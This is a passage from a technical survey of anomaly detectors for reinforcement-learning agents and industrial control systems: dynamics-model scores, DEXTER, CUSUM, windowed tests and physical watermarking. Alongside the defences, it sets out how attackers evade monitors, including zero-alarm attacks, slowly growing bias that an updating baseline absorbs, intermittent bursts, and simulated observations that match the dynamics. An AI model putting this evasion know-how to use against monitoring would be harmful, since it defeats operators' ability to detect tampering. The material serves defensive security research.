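Here q is the probability density that the model assigns to the observed next state, so uₜ is large when the state is surprising. The values μ(t) and σ(t) are the mean and standard deviation of uₜ at the same time step in clean episodes. They correct for phases when the system is always hard to predict, such as the start of a CartPole episode. The last stage averages out brief fluctuations.

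The second stage also detects readings that fit the model too well. Suppose an attacker simulates eight sensors but forgets to add noise, so every false reading equals the model's prediction. A score based only on large errors would rate these steps as normal. If the real noise is Gaussian and the model is accurate, zₜ is 2.0 at every such step, compared with an average of 0.8 in clean operation.

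Mittag and colleagues tested the scores on six tasks, with ten separately trained agents for each task. The faults were random sensor noise, sensors that dropped to zero, a sudden shift in the readings, and a stuck motor. The averages were:

| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Forward and backward models, averaged over 20 steps | 0.958 |
| Dynamics-model error of Haider and colleagues | 0.917 |
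| Autoencoder | 0.861 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 |
| Kernel density | 0.715 |

The forward-only version raised the alarm about two steps sooner than the two-model version. It also scored 0.002 higher, but that difference could be due to chance. The two-model version's lead over Haider and colleagues' score was largest for the weakest faults (0.923 against 0.827).

Much of this lead may come from the averaging. For faults of medium strength, averaging over 20 steps instead of scoring single steps raised the AUROC by 0.040, about as much as the whole lead, but delayed the alarm by four steps. The description of the comparison includes no such averaging for Haider and colleagues' score, which might improve in the same way. Correcting for the time step added only 0.009 to the AUROC but made the alarm come 16 steps earlier.

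Including the actions added just 0.010. Mittag and colleagues attribute this to the agents nearly always taking the same action in the same state, so the state already gives most of the information the action would. Actions should matter more for agents that choose randomly, and they are essential for detecting attacks that delay observations.

One of the six tasks was a simplified version of the video game Breakout, in which the agent observes images. The researchers used a fixed random projection to reduce each observation from 1,600 binary pixels to 128 numbers before scoring it. The two-model score had an AUROC of 0.909 on this task, its lowest of the six, compared with 0.805 for Haider and colleagues' score.

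### Patterns in a window of observations

Some attacks keep every step plausible and change only the pattern over several steps. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) introduces DEXTER, a detector for such patterns. At each step, DEXTER calculates many statistics on each sensor's last ten readings, including the number of peaks, the correlation between successive readings, and the strength of different frequencies.

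DEXTER then scores these statistics with an isolation forest, which needs only clean data for training. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random values until each point stands alone. Unusual points take fewer splits to isolate, so they get higher anomaly scores. DEXTER trains one isolation forest per sensor and averages their scores.

In the main tests, the sensors were noisy from the start of the episode. From a random moment on, the noise at each step depended on the noise one or two steps earlier, while its overall size stayed the same. A smudge on a camera lens similarly produces errors that persist from one reading to the next. Nasvytis and colleagues also repeated some of Haider and colleagues' tests. The table gives the range of AUROC values in each group of tests. Acrobot is a pendulum with two joints.

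| Test | DEXTER | Dynamics-model error |
|---|---|---|
| Signal made only of noise | 0.83–0.89 | 0.50–0.51 |
| CartPole, sensor noise becomes correlated | 0.81–0.93 | 0.51–0.62 |
| Acrobot, sensor noise becomes correlated | 0.71–0.99 | 0.50–0.57 |
| Reacher, sensor noise becomes correlated | 0.60–0.97 | 0.50–0.87 |
| CartPole, minor disturbances | 0.72–0.76 | 0.59–0.82 |
| CartPole, severe disturbances | 0.55–0.71 | 0.90–1.00 |

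The signal made only of noise shows why the dynamics model fails. During training, each reading was independent of the one before, so the model learned to predict the same range of values whatever came earlier. Correlated readings fall within that range as often as independent ones, so the prediction errors don't grow. But the correlation itself is strong evidence of an attack: if it is 0.95 between successive readings, as in the paper's illustration, each new reading adds about 1.2 nats of evidence, more than 200 times as much as the biased sensor. The dynamics-model score misses this evidence because it treats each error separately.

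The dynamics model does better than DEXTER at detecting severe disturbances, which a single step can reveal. Nasvytis and colleagues expected this because DEXTER needs a whole window of readings, and they suggest combining the two approaches. But the need for a window doesn't explain why DEXTER had a higher AUROC for the minor version of a disturbance than for the severe one in nine of ten comparisons on CartPole and Reacher. A score that responds to the disturbance should have a higher AUROC for the severe version, so part of DEXTER's success with minor disturbances may have some other cause.

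DEXTER examines each sensor separately and ignores the actions. It would therefore miss the attack described earlier, which swaps left and right in the pole's reported state, if the pole normally moves equally in both directions.

The statistics also take time to compute. In the comparison by Mittag and colleagues, DEXTER took between 4 and 117 milliseconds per step, depending on the task, while their own two-model score took about 0.002 milliseconds. The robot arm described earlier has 50 milliseconds for each control step, so DEXTER would be too slow for it on the largest inputs. *DEEDEE* proposes a faster set of features and reports accuracy equal to or better than that of earlier detectors on standard benchmarks, without training a dynamics model.

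Nasvytis and colleagues mention illusory attacks as one reason to look for correlations over time, but they tested noise and faults, not attackers.

### How the policy reacts

An attack can change an image by much less than the error of a good prediction model, so comparing the received image with the predicted one can miss the attack. The visual-foresight detector of Lin and colleagues, described earlier, instead compares the actions the policy would take on the two images.

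The detector first predicts the current frame x̂ₜ from the previous m frames and actions. It then runs the policy on both the predicted frame and the observed frame xₜ, and adds up the differences between the resulting action probabilities:

D = Σₐ |π(a | x̂ₜ) − π(a | xₜ)|.

D is 0 if the policy gives the same action probabilities for both frames, and 2 if it would certainly choose different actions. Suppose the policy pushes the cart right with probability 0.9 on the predicted frame and 0.2 on the observed one. The probabilities of pushing left are then 0.1 and 0.8, so D = |0.9 − 0.2| + |0.1 − 0.8| = 1.4. The detector raises an alarm if D exceeds a threshold H.

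This comparison works because an attacker designs the perturbation to change the policy's action. An ordinary prediction error, such as a slightly blurred background, usually has little effect on the action even if it alters many more pixels. In the experiments, the attacker could change each pixel by at most 0.003. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, that is less than the gap between adjacent brightness levels in a normal 256-level grey-scale image.

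#### The experiments

Lin and colleagues tested the detector on the Atari games Pong, Seaquest, Freeway, Chopper Command and Ms. Pac-Man. For each game, they trained the prediction model, which needs no examples of attacks, on a million frames of play (about 18 hours). The agent took a random action 30% of the time so that the training data would cover a wider range of situations. The model has separate parts that encode the frames, apply the effect of the action, and draw the next frame.

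The attacker knew the policy's weights and altered each frame with probability one half, using the fast gradient sign method or one of two stronger methods that refine the perturbation in several steps. The researchers compared their detector with three that examine a single frame. One smooths the image and checks whether the policy's output changes. Another uses an autoencoder with almost the same architecture as the prediction model, but without the actions as input. The third randomly switches off parts of the policy network and measures how much its output varies over 30 repetitions.

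The visual-foresight detector did better overall in all five games, as measured by curves of precision (the share of alarms that were correct) against recall (the share of attacks that raised an alarm). In a further test, the attacker altered 200 frames in a row, and D stayed high throughout. The prediction model was using altered frames by then, but the perturbations, which the attacker had designed to fool the policy, had little effect on its predictions.

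The detector depends heavily on accurate predictions. The researchers tested versions of the Pong model saved at six points in its training, from 40,000 to 640,000 steps, and the more accurate versions were better at detecting attacks. They consider the method suitable for games and controlled robot workplaces, but doubt it would transfer easily to open environments, where the next image is much harder to predict.

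Two choices in the test probably helped the detector. The first was to count only attacks that changed the agent's action. Lin and colleagues explain that including failed attacks could make the results look unreasonably good. But including them could make their own detector look worse, because its score, D, measures a change in the action and would be low for many failed attacks. A failed attack does no immediate harm, but detecting it could warn the defender before another succeeds.

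The second was to attack half of all frames, which makes high precision easier to reach. A detector that catches 90% of attacked frames and flags 10% of clean ones has a precision of 90% if half the frames are attacked, but about 8% if only one in a hundred is.

An attacker who knew about the detector, unlike the one in these tests, could send a series of false frames that each follow from the earlier ones. The policy would then react the same way to both frames, and D would be close to zero.

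#### The shape of the loss

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023) also use the policy network, but they examine the local shape of its loss around the observation. This loss measures how strongly the network's output disagrees with a given action. The method requires the network's weights but no prediction model or earlier observations.

A simple policy shows why the shape of the loss could reveal an attack. Suppose the agent pushes the cart right with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−wx)), where x is the reported lean and w sets how sharply p changes with x. The loss for a push to the right is −log p, and its curvature at x is w²p(1 − p). The curvature is about 25 times as high when both directions are equally likely (p = 0.5) as when p = 0.99. An attacker with a small budget can often move an observation only just past the point where the more likely action switches, where the curvature is high.

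In the same example, such a score could raise a false alarm on a clean observation of a nearly upright pole, which lies in the same region because either push is reasonable. The score could also miss an attacker with a larger budget, who could move the observation well past the boundary, where the curvature is low again. It could miss replayed and delayed observations too, because they are genuine and the loss around them has its normal shape.

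### Choosing a score

The table summarises what each type of score can and cannot detect. The last row follows from the simple policy above.

| Score | Trained on | Catches | Blind to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance or density | Clean observations | Rare readings and combinations of readings, including those caused by earlier damage | Genuine observations at the wrong time |
| Reconstruction error | Clean observations | Combinations of readings that the autoencoder can't reproduce | Genuine observations at the wrong time, and unusual ones it happens to reproduce |
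| Dynamics-model error | Clean states and actions | Readings that don't follow from the last reading and action | Correlated noise, and unfamiliar states that change as predicted |
| Window statistics (DEXTER) | Windows of clean observations | Changes in the pattern of a sensor's readings | Contradictions between sensors, or between readings and actions |
| Difference between actions | Clean frames and actions, plus the trained policy | Tiny perturbations that change the action | False frames that match the prediction, and perturbations that don't change the action |
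| Shape of the loss | The trained policy | Observations pushed just past a decision boundary | Genuine observations, and large perturbations |

A defender can run several scores at once, but adding one doesn't always help. Mittag and colleagues combined their two-model score with a distance score for states and actions, expecting the distance score to catch unfamiliar states in which every step is predictable. The AUROC was essentially unchanged, and the alarm came almost five steps later than with the two-model score alone. But none of their four main faults was designed to produce predictable steps in unfamiliar states, so the result is weak evidence of how the combination would perform against an attacker who does that deliberately.

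### An attacker who simulates the dynamics

None of these scores can detect a perfect illusory attack, which simulates the system exactly from the first step. The attack generates each false observation from the previous one and the agent's latest action, using the system's true dynamics, so any score based on one step of the dynamics has the same distribution as it would without an attack.

Using a more accurate dynamics model, averaging over 20 steps or calculating window statistics doesn't help detect perfect illusory attacks, because whole sequences of observations and actions have the same distribution with or without the attack. Every false observation would fit a perfect model of the system's physics, and a flawed model would make the same errors on false observations as on real ones. The detector of Haider and colleagues, which Franzmeyer and colleagues used in their experiments,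 therefore flagged these attacks only about as often as clean episodes.

If an attacker takes over partway through an episode, the switch to a different, simulated state produces one step that doesn't fit the dynamics. Averaging can hide that step. If it has a z of 5 and clean steps average 0.8, the average over 20 steps rises only to about 1.0, which roughly one clean window in 15 would reach by chance. The step's own score still stands out clearly, so a detector should monitor both the individual scores and the average.

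## Turning scores into an alarm

Besides a score for each step, the defender needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. The rule determines how often false alarms occur, how long an attack runs before detection, and how much harm an attacker who knows the rule can do without triggering it.

### Why a threshold for each step fails

The simplest rule raises an alarm whenever a score exceeds a threshold. Suppose the defender sets the threshold so that 1% of scores on clean steps exceed it. If the scores are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a clean episode of 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.996%.

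To limit false alarms to 1% of 1,000-step episodes, the defender can let only about one clean step in 100,000 exceed the threshold. For a Gaussian score, this puts the threshold 4.26 standard deviations above the clean average, compared with 2.33 if 1% of clean steps could exceed it. An attack that raises the average score by half a standard deviation would then trigger an alarm in only 8% of episodes, even if it lasted the whole episode.

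*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) recommends stating the expected time between false alarms instead of a false alarm rate, because a rate is hard to interpret unless you know how often the detector makes a decision. For example, the robot arm from earlier sections makes 20 control steps a second, so a detector that averages 10,000 steps between false alarms would give its operator one about every eight minutes.

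### Four rules

Control engineers usually start from the prediction errors of all the sensors, written together as rₜ, and reduce them to one number with the same formula as the Mahalanobis distance,

dₜ = rₜᵀ Σ⁻¹ rₜ,

where Σ is the covariance of the errors in clean operation. The single-step rule, known as the chi-squared detector, raises an alarm if dₜ exceeds a threshold. If the errors are Gaussian, dₜ has a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are sensors, so the defender can look the threshold up. With three sensors and alarms on 5% of clean steps, it is 7.81. This rule suits large, brief errors, such as the jump when an attacker takes over partway through an episode.

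The windowed chi-squared test adds up the last ℓ values and raises an alarm if

dₜ₋ₗ₊₁ + … + dₜ > c.

*Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (Tunga, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) takes the threshold c from a chi-squared distribution with ℓ times as many degrees of freedom. The test suits attacks that last about as long as the window. Clean steps dilute the signal from a shorter attack, and the test excludes anything older than ℓ steps. Neighbouring windows share all but one of their steps, so false alarms tend to cluster.

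Wald's sequential probability ratio test adds up log-likelihood ratios and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough in either direction. With q for the distribution of a score x under attack and p for its clean distribution, the total after n steps is

Sₙ = Σ log [q(xᵢ) / p(xᵢ)].

The test raises an alarm when Sₙ reaches log [(1 − β)/α] and declares the system clean when Sₙ falls to log [β/(1 − α)], where α is the false alarm rate and β the miss rate. For α = 1% and β = 5%, the limits are 4.55 and −2.99. On the sensor with a bias of 0.1, the test needs about 840 readings on average if there is an attack and 580 if there isn't, compared with 1,580 for a fixed-length test with the same error rates. It suits cases where an attack is either present from the start or absent throughout, because an attacker who waits until the test has declared the system clean avoids it.

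CUSUM never declares the system clean. It updates a running sum,

Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + log [q(xₜ) / p(xₜ)]),

and raises an alarm when Gₜ reaches a threshold h. It suits attacks that begin at an unknown time and continue. The reset at zero stops an attacker from building up credit by waiting. Without it, a sum designed to detect a shift of 0.5 standard deviations would fall to about −1,250 over 10,000 clean steps, and an attack of that size would need another 10,000 steps just to bring it back to zero.

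### CUSUM on a Gaussian score

Suppose the score x has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in clean operation, and an attack raises the mean by δ. The sum then changes by δx − δ²/2 at each step, before any reset. According to *Robust Quickest Correlation Change Detection in High-Dimensional Random Vectors* (2024), Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that a threshold of log γ is enough to keep the average time to a false alarm to at least γ steps. For γ = 10,000, the threshold is 9.2.

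The expected delay is roughly the threshold divided by the evidence per step, which is the KL divergence δ²/2. A shift of 0.5 therefore takes about 9.2/0.125 = 74 steps to detect, and a shift of 0.1 takes about 9.2/0.005 = 1,840.

*Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) explains that Lorden's measure gives a worst-case delay, assuming the least favourable starting time and the least favourable readings before it. A later measure by Moshe Pollak averages over those readings. Lorden's is the safer choice if the attacker can decide when to start. By Lorden's measure, no rule with the same average time to a false alarm beats CUSUM if the scores are independent and the defender knows their distributions before and after the attack starts.

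Making false alarms rarer adds little delay. If the robot's operator accepts one false alarm a day, the average time between them must be 1.73 million steps. The threshold then rises from 9.2 to 14.4, and the delay in detecting a shift of 0.5 standard deviations rises from 74 steps to 115, or 5.7 seconds. That is too slow for the robot, whose chance of recovery fell sharply within two seconds. An attack would have to shift the score by about 0.85 standard deviations to be detected in that time.

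Lorden's threshold is higher than necessary. A more accurate approximation shows that a threshold of 9.2 gives about 140,000 steps between false alarms when the design shift is 0.5, and more than two million when it is 0.1. To get 10,000 steps, the defender can lower the threshold to 6.6 for a shift of 0.5 and to 3.9 for a shift of 0.1, which cuts the delays to about 49 and 610 steps.

### Choosing the design shift

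The defender has to choose δ before knowing the attack. If the true shift is μ, a CUSUM designed for δ = 0.5 changes by 0.5μ − 0.125 per step on average, before resets. This average is negative for any constant shift below 0.25, so only a run of unusually high scores can trigger an alarm.

The table gives approximate average delays in steps. Each rule has a threshold that gives 10,000 steps between false alarms.

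| True shift | Single-step threshold | CUSUM designed for 0.5 | CUSUM designed for 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6,800 | 1,500 | 610 |
| 0.25 | 3,800 | 200 | 190 |
| 0.5 | 1,600 | 49 | 87 |
| 1 | 305 | 18 | 42 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 14 |

The CUSUM designed for 0.5 eventually detects a shift of 0.1, because the attack makes chance runs of high scores more common. But as the threshold rises, the delay grows much faster than it does for a shift above 0.25. If the defender wants a million steps between false alarms, the CUSUM designed for 0.5 takes about 25,000 steps to detect a shift of 0.1, while the one designed for 0.1 takes about 1,500.

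A CUSUM with a small design shift closes this gap but reacts slowly to large errors. The defender can run two or three CUSUMs with different design shifts, plus a single-step threshold for the largest errors. Each extra rule adds false alarms, so the defender has to raise all the thresholds slightly.

### An attacker who knows the false alarm limit

The usual formula for the detection delay treats the attack as fixed. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, consider an attacker who knows the required time between false alarms, γ, and makes the attack weaker as γ grows. They derive conditions under which the delay grows in proportion to γ rather than to log γ. The alarm then takes as long as a false alarm would, to within a constant factor.

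For the Gaussian score, suppose γ is 10,000 and the attacker chooses a shift of 0.01. Even a CUSUM designed for exactly this shift takes about 5,600 steps to raise an alarm. If the defender increases γ to a million and the attacker cuts the shift to 0.001, the delay grows to about 560,000 steps.

But such a weak attack may do little harm, so Ramtin and colleagues multiply the delay by a measure of damage per step. If damage is proportional to the shift, the total before the alarm is the shift times the delay. With γ at 10,000 and a CUSUM designed for the attacker's exact shift, this total is about 25 for a shift of 0.5, 61 for 0.1, 77 for 0.03 and 56 for 0.01. The attacker does the most damage with a shift of a few hundredths of a standard deviation, and a smaller shift does less. If only large errors do harm, the best shift for the attacker is larger.

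### Attacks that never trigger an alarm

An attacker who can compute the defender's predictions and replace the readings can always avoid alarms. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) calls this a zero-alarm attack. The attacker replaces the natural prediction error with one just small enough to avoid an alarm.

Their CUSUM doesn't assume any particular attack. It adds dₜ − b at each step. The slack b has to exceed the number of sensors, because that is the average of dₜ when there is no attack. With a smaller slack, the sum would climb until it triggered a false alarm, however high the threshold.

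Tunga and colleagues compared the rules for three sensors, with each rule raising alarms on 5% of clean steps. The last column gives the largest error, combined over the three sensors, that an attacker can keep up forever.

| Rule | Limit on the sum of dₜ | Average dₜ allowed | Error, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 7.81 | 7.81 | 2.79 |
| Window of 4 steps | 21.03 | 5.26 | 2.29 |
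| Window of 50 steps | 179.58 | 3.59 | 1.90 |
| CUSUM with the minimum slack | – | 3.00 | 1.73 |

(The published attack on the windowed test divides by the window length where it should divide by its square root. The table uses the square root, which also agrees with their result that long windows approach CUSUM.)

Memory therefore reduces the damage this attacker can do, but not by a large factor. For two sensors and false alarm rates between 1% and 10%, Murguia and Ruths write that the attacker can do at least twice as much damage under the single-step rule as under CUSUM, though their formula gives between 1.5 and 2.1 times as much. In their simulation of a chemical reactor, where the slack was twice the minimum, the attacker did 28% more damage under the single-step rule. If the plant is unstable without control, the damage can grow without limit under either rule.

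An attacker who keeps dₜ at or below b from the first step can never increase the CUSUM sum, whatever its value. The attacker needs to know the current sum only to introduce one large error at the start, and the effect of that error fades in a stable system. This limits an advantage that Murguia and Ruths see in CUSUM, that the attacker needs to know the current sum, which the system never transmits.

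Zero-alarm attacks are easy to find in other ways. Real prediction errors vary in size and sign, but the errors under a zero-alarm attack can keep the same value at every step. The detector in *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (2020) tracks the signs of the errors to catch such non-random behaviour. For example, twenty positive errors in a row would occur by chance in about one in a million sequences of that length.

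Some attackers trigger alarms, but only at the usual false alarm rate. The single-step rule checks only whether dₜ exceeds the threshold, so if the false alarm rate is 5%, an attacker can introduce errors of any size in 5% of the steps. Tunga and colleagues note that such attacks can do unlimited damage unless the defender adds another test. A simple one would be to record how far dₜ exceeds the threshold at each alarm.

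### Comparisons on industrial systems

Urbina and colleagues compared single-step thresholds with CUSUM on industrial systems. They call a single-step test stateless and a test with memory stateful, and found that the vast majority of earlier studies used stateless tests. Their attacker knows the detector and adapts the attack to whatever threshold is set, so the detection rate is always zero. They instead measured how much harm an undetected attack can do for a given time between false alarms.

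In a room-sized water treatment plant, the attacker made a tank's water level appear to rise more slowly than it did. The controller closes the inlet at 0.8 metres and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres, so the attacker needed to hide a difference of 0.3 metres. In 20 undetected attacks averaging 40 minutes each, CUSUM could prevent a spill while raising a false alarm about every 170 minutes. The single-step test could prevent one only with a threshold so low that it raised false alarms frequently.

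The 170-minute figure comes from an eight-hour clean run, which is only long enough for about three such alarms. With three alarms, a 95% interval for the average time between them is roughly 55 minutes to 13 hours.

CUSUM also limited the damage better than the single-step test on recorded traffic from a large American water facility and in a simulation of a power grid. The single-step test did better only in the grid simulation, at thresholds so low that false alarms came every few seconds. The attacks were greedy, meaning the attacker chose the most damaging reading at each step without planning ahead. An attacker who planned the whole sequence might do more harm.

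The prediction model also mattered. In the grid simulation, an attacker could do about a tenth as much damage against a model that used the control commands as against one that used only past readings. In an attack on the water's acidity, with CUSUM applied to all three models, the attacker needed more than five minutes to reach a harmful level against the best model and less than three against the other two.

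### Intermittent attacks

An attacker can concentrate the permitted error in a few steps. With the 50-step window in the table above, for example, the attacker can set 49 prediction errors to zero and introduce one error of 13.4 standard deviations without exceeding the limit. A single-step threshold would catch this immediately.

A CUSUM's sum falls when the attacker pauses. Suppose the attacker biases the score by one standard deviation for 10 steps and then pauses for 30. A CUSUM designed for a shift of 0.5 standard deviations gains 3.75 on average during each burst and loses about the same during the pause. The average bias is 0.25, exactly at the edge of this CUSUM's blind spot. A second CUSUM, designed for a shift of 1 and tuned to 10,000 steps between false alarms, would raise an alarm in more than a fifth of the bursts.

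A longer memory helps against weak attacks that recur, and a shorter one helps against brief, strong attacks. Since the attacker can choose the attack schedule after learning the detection rule, no single window length or design shift is best.

### Correlated scores and clean drift

The formulas above assume that clean scores are independent, but an agent's scores are often correlated. A gust of wind or an unusual position can raise several in a row. If each score has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, the variance of a long sum triples. By a rough calculation, a CUSUM designed for a shift of 0.5 and tuned for 10,000 steps between false alarms would then raise a false alarm about every 200 steps.

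Averaging scores before applying CUSUM causes the same problem. Mittag and colleagues recommend averaging over 20 steps, but consecutive averages then share 19 of their 20 values, so their correlation is about 0.95 even when the original scores are independent. The defender can instead apply CUSUM to the unaveraged scores, or to the errors of a model that predicts each score from the previous ones.

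Clean operation can also change as a motor wears or a room warms up. If the average clean score rises by 0.1, the same CUSUM's time between false alarms falls from 10,000 steps to about 1,500. An attack that raises the average score by 0.1 has the same effect, so the detector can't distinguish the two.

If a detector keeps updating its clean average, an attacker can hide a growing bias by increasing it slowly. Suppose the average has a memory of about 1,000 steps and the attacker increases the bias by 0.0001 per step. The average follows about 1,000 steps behind, so the bias measured against it settles at about 0.1 while the true bias grows without limit. Limiting how far the average may move from its original value would prevent this.

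A detector can also allow for a range of clean conditions from the start. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) shows that the detection delay then depends on the KL divergence between the attack and the most similar clean distribution in the range. If the clean average may lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2, an attack that moves it to 0.5 is only 0.3 from the nearest clean average. With a threshold of 9.2, the delay rises from 74 steps to about 205.

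### Setting the threshold on clean runs

The formulas rarely hold exactly, so the defender should set the threshold using recorded clean runs. These runs must be separate from those used to train the prediction model, because the model's errors on its training data are usually too small and would make the threshold too low.

One simple choice of alarm threshold is the highest score in the held-out data. Mittag and colleagues set the threshold for the dynamics-model error this way in their benchmark, and describe the choice as conservative. How conservative it is depends on the amount of held-out data. With 10,000 independent held-out steps, a new clean episode of 1,000 steps still has a 9% chance of exceeding the threshold. A single glitch in the held-out data can also raise the threshold so far that the detector misses most attacks.

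A better method is to calibrate on whole episodes. The defender runs the complete detector, including CUSUM, on 999 clean episodes, records the highest value the sum reaches in each, and sets the threshold at the tenth-highest of these values. A new clean episode then has a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold. This is a form of conformal prediction, so it works for any distribution and for correlated scores within an episode, as long as the new episode comes from the same conditions as the calibration episodes.

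The 1% false alarm rate is an average over possible calibration sets. With 999 calibration episodes, the defender's actual rate will usually lie between 0.5% and 1.7%. With 99 episodes and the threshold set at the highest calibration score, it could be anywhere from almost zero to 3.7%.

Systems that run continuously have no episodes to rank, so a defender can instead use anytime-valid statistical methods, whose guarantees hold no matter how often the defender checks the result. Many of these methods use an e-process, a running measure of evidence that starts at 1. In clean operation its average never exceeds 1, whatever rule the defender uses to decide when to stop. The probability that it ever reaches 100 during clean operation is therefore at most 1%, even over an unlimited run.

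*A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) builds change detectors from e-processes. For any fixed increase Δ in the average score, the detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the required time between false alarms, as with CUSUM. The bound on this delay is proportional to 1/Δ², so no single bound covers every attack. The results assume independent observations, so a defender with correlated scores still has to model the correlation first.

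## Giving the defender knowledge the attacker lacks

A detector that only watches the trajectory can't find an attacker who reproduces the statistics of clean operation. To catch one, the defender needs to know something the attacker doesn't, or to have information the attacker can't alter. In *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues propose active detection, in which the defender changes the commands or the system so that an otherwise hidden attack leaves evidence. A defender can also gain an advantage by learning the system better than the attacker has.

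### Why a replay can go unnoticed

Replayed readings often remain consistent with the controller's commands, even though they don't respond to them. A controller that computes each command from the latest reading gives the same command for a recorded reading as it gave during the recording, and the next recorded reading shows the effect of that command.

Most controllers also keep a running estimate of the state, which usually differs between the start of the recording and the start of the replay. Weerakkody, Sinopoli and colleagues (2016), in *Information Flow for Security in Control Systems*, show that in a linear system each step multiplies the resulting mismatch by

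F = (A + BL)(I − KC).

Here A describes how the state changes on its own, B how commands change it, and C how the sensors measure it. L is the controller's rule for turning its estimate into a command, and K sets how far each reading corrects the estimate. If F is stable, the mismatch dies out and the total KL divergence stays bounded however long the replay lasts. An unstable F makes the mismatch grow, which reveals the replay.

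### A random signal that only the defender knows

Mo and Sinopoli proposed a remedy in 2009. The defender adds a small random amount eₜ to each intended command u*ₜ and keeps a record of it:

uₜ = u*ₜ + eₜ, with eₜ ~ N(0, W).

The defender can add a secret random signal, called a watermark, to its actions. Without an attack, the watermark's effect appears in the next sensor readings. If an attacker replays recorded readings, they contain the effects of old watermarks, which are unrelated to the current ones. Cryptographers similarly use a random number, called a nonce, to prove that a message is fresh.

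One way to look for the watermark is to simulate the system with the same random additions and multiply the simulated output by the actual readings. The product averages above zero in clean operation and zero during a replay. According to Weerakkody and colleagues, this correlation test can also distinguish an attack from an ordinary fault.

The likelihood-ratio test uses the evidence more fully. *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks* (2018) describes the two distributions it compares. With one sensor, a clean reading y is normally distributed around the watermark's expected effect g, with variance V. A replayed reading is distributed around zero, with variance V + U, where U is the variance of the watermark's effect. The defender therefore raises an alarm when

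(y − g)²/V − y²/(V + U)

exceeds a threshold, or adds up this quantity over many readings.

Suppose a controller holds the water level in a tank at a set point. At each step, random disturbances move the level with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre. The sensor is exact, and each command cancels the previous deviation. The table shows how the size of the watermark affects control and detection when the defender uses the best test.

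| Increase in the level's mean squared error | Evidence of a replay per reading (nats) | Readings for 95% detection at a 1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | never |
| 1% | 0.005 | 1,580 |
| 10% | 0.052 | 160 |
| 40% | 0.23 | 40 |

The 1% watermark moves the level by only 0.1 standard deviations, so detecting a replay takes as many readings as detecting the biased sensor from the earlier sections. If the robot arm had the same dynamics, detecting a replay within its 40 control steps would require the 40% watermark.

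If an agent's policy picks actions at random, those choices already serve as a watermark of this kind, as long as the detector records them and the attacker can't read them. A policy that always takes the same action in the same state doesn't provide one.

### What the watermark costs

For linear systems with several sensors, Weerakkody and colleagues derive a lower limit on the evidence per step during a replay:

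evidence ≥ ½ tr(S⁻¹ C M Cᵀ), where M = F M Fᵀ + B W Bᵀ.

S is the covariance of the prediction errors in clean operation, and M is the covariance of the mismatch that the current watermarks alone cause in the state. The old watermarks in the recording can only add to the evidence. Both the limit and the extra control cost grow in proportion to the watermark's covariance W.

In 1,000 simulated runs of a vehicle moving along a line, each 200 steps long, the watermark raised the quantity the controller tries to minimize, the average of the squared state plus the squared command, by 40%. The evidence per step from a replay stayed above the calculated limit with the watermark and converged to zero without it.

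A 40% increase is a lot to accept for protection against an attack that may never happen. *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems* (2014) and *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (2019) treat the choice of watermark as an optimisation problem, in which the defender gives up some control performance for better detection. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) explains that, in the usual linear theory with a quadratic cost, the best controller is the same whatever the size of the watermark. A defender can therefore tune the watermark without redesigning the controller. A policy trained by reinforcement learning, however, may need retraining, because random actions can take it into states it handles badly.

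Independent random additions can also raise the control cost more than another watermark would. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) compared them with a watermark made from delayed feedback, in a simulation of a process with two pumps. The control cost was 0.79 without a watermark, 1.04 with the random additions (a 32% increase) and 0.87 with the delayed feedback (a 10% increase). Delayed feedback also led to faster detection of the replay.

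Trapiello, Rotondo and colleagues try to avoid the loss altogether in *Detection of replay attacks in CPSs using observer-based signature compensation*. Their method adds a sine wave to a randomly chosen subset of the system's outputs, estimates the wave in each output, and compensates for it in the control loop. During a replay, the estimator no longer receives live feedback, so its error grows exponentially until it crosses a threshold.

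Most of these results come from simulations. Ahmed (2022), in *A practical physical watermarking approach to detect replay attacks in a CPS*, tried a watermark on WADI, a water distribution testbed, and had to solve several practical problems.

### Attackers a watermark doesn't catch

Whether a watermark works depends on what the attacker can read. If an attacker simulates the water tank perfectly but can't read the commands, each false reading still leaves at least 0.050 nats of evidence with the 10% watermark, almost as much as in a replay. If the attacker can read the executed commands, watermark included, the simulated tank responds to them as the real one would, and the false readings leave no evidence. Random actions therefore can't expose a perfect illusory attack, in which the attacker sees every action. Each command only has to stay secret until the attacker must report the reading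 it affects, so an attacker who learns each command one step late can still be caught.

Even when the commands are hidden, an attacker who reads the real sensors can calculate the effect of their own interference and subtract it from the readings. If the interference has raised the water level by 5 millimetres, the attacker takes 5 millimetres off each reading. The altered readings still contain the watermark's effect, because the real ones did. Weerakkody and colleagues conclude that watermarks fail against attacks of this type, in which the change to the prediction errors doesn't depend on the defender's commands.

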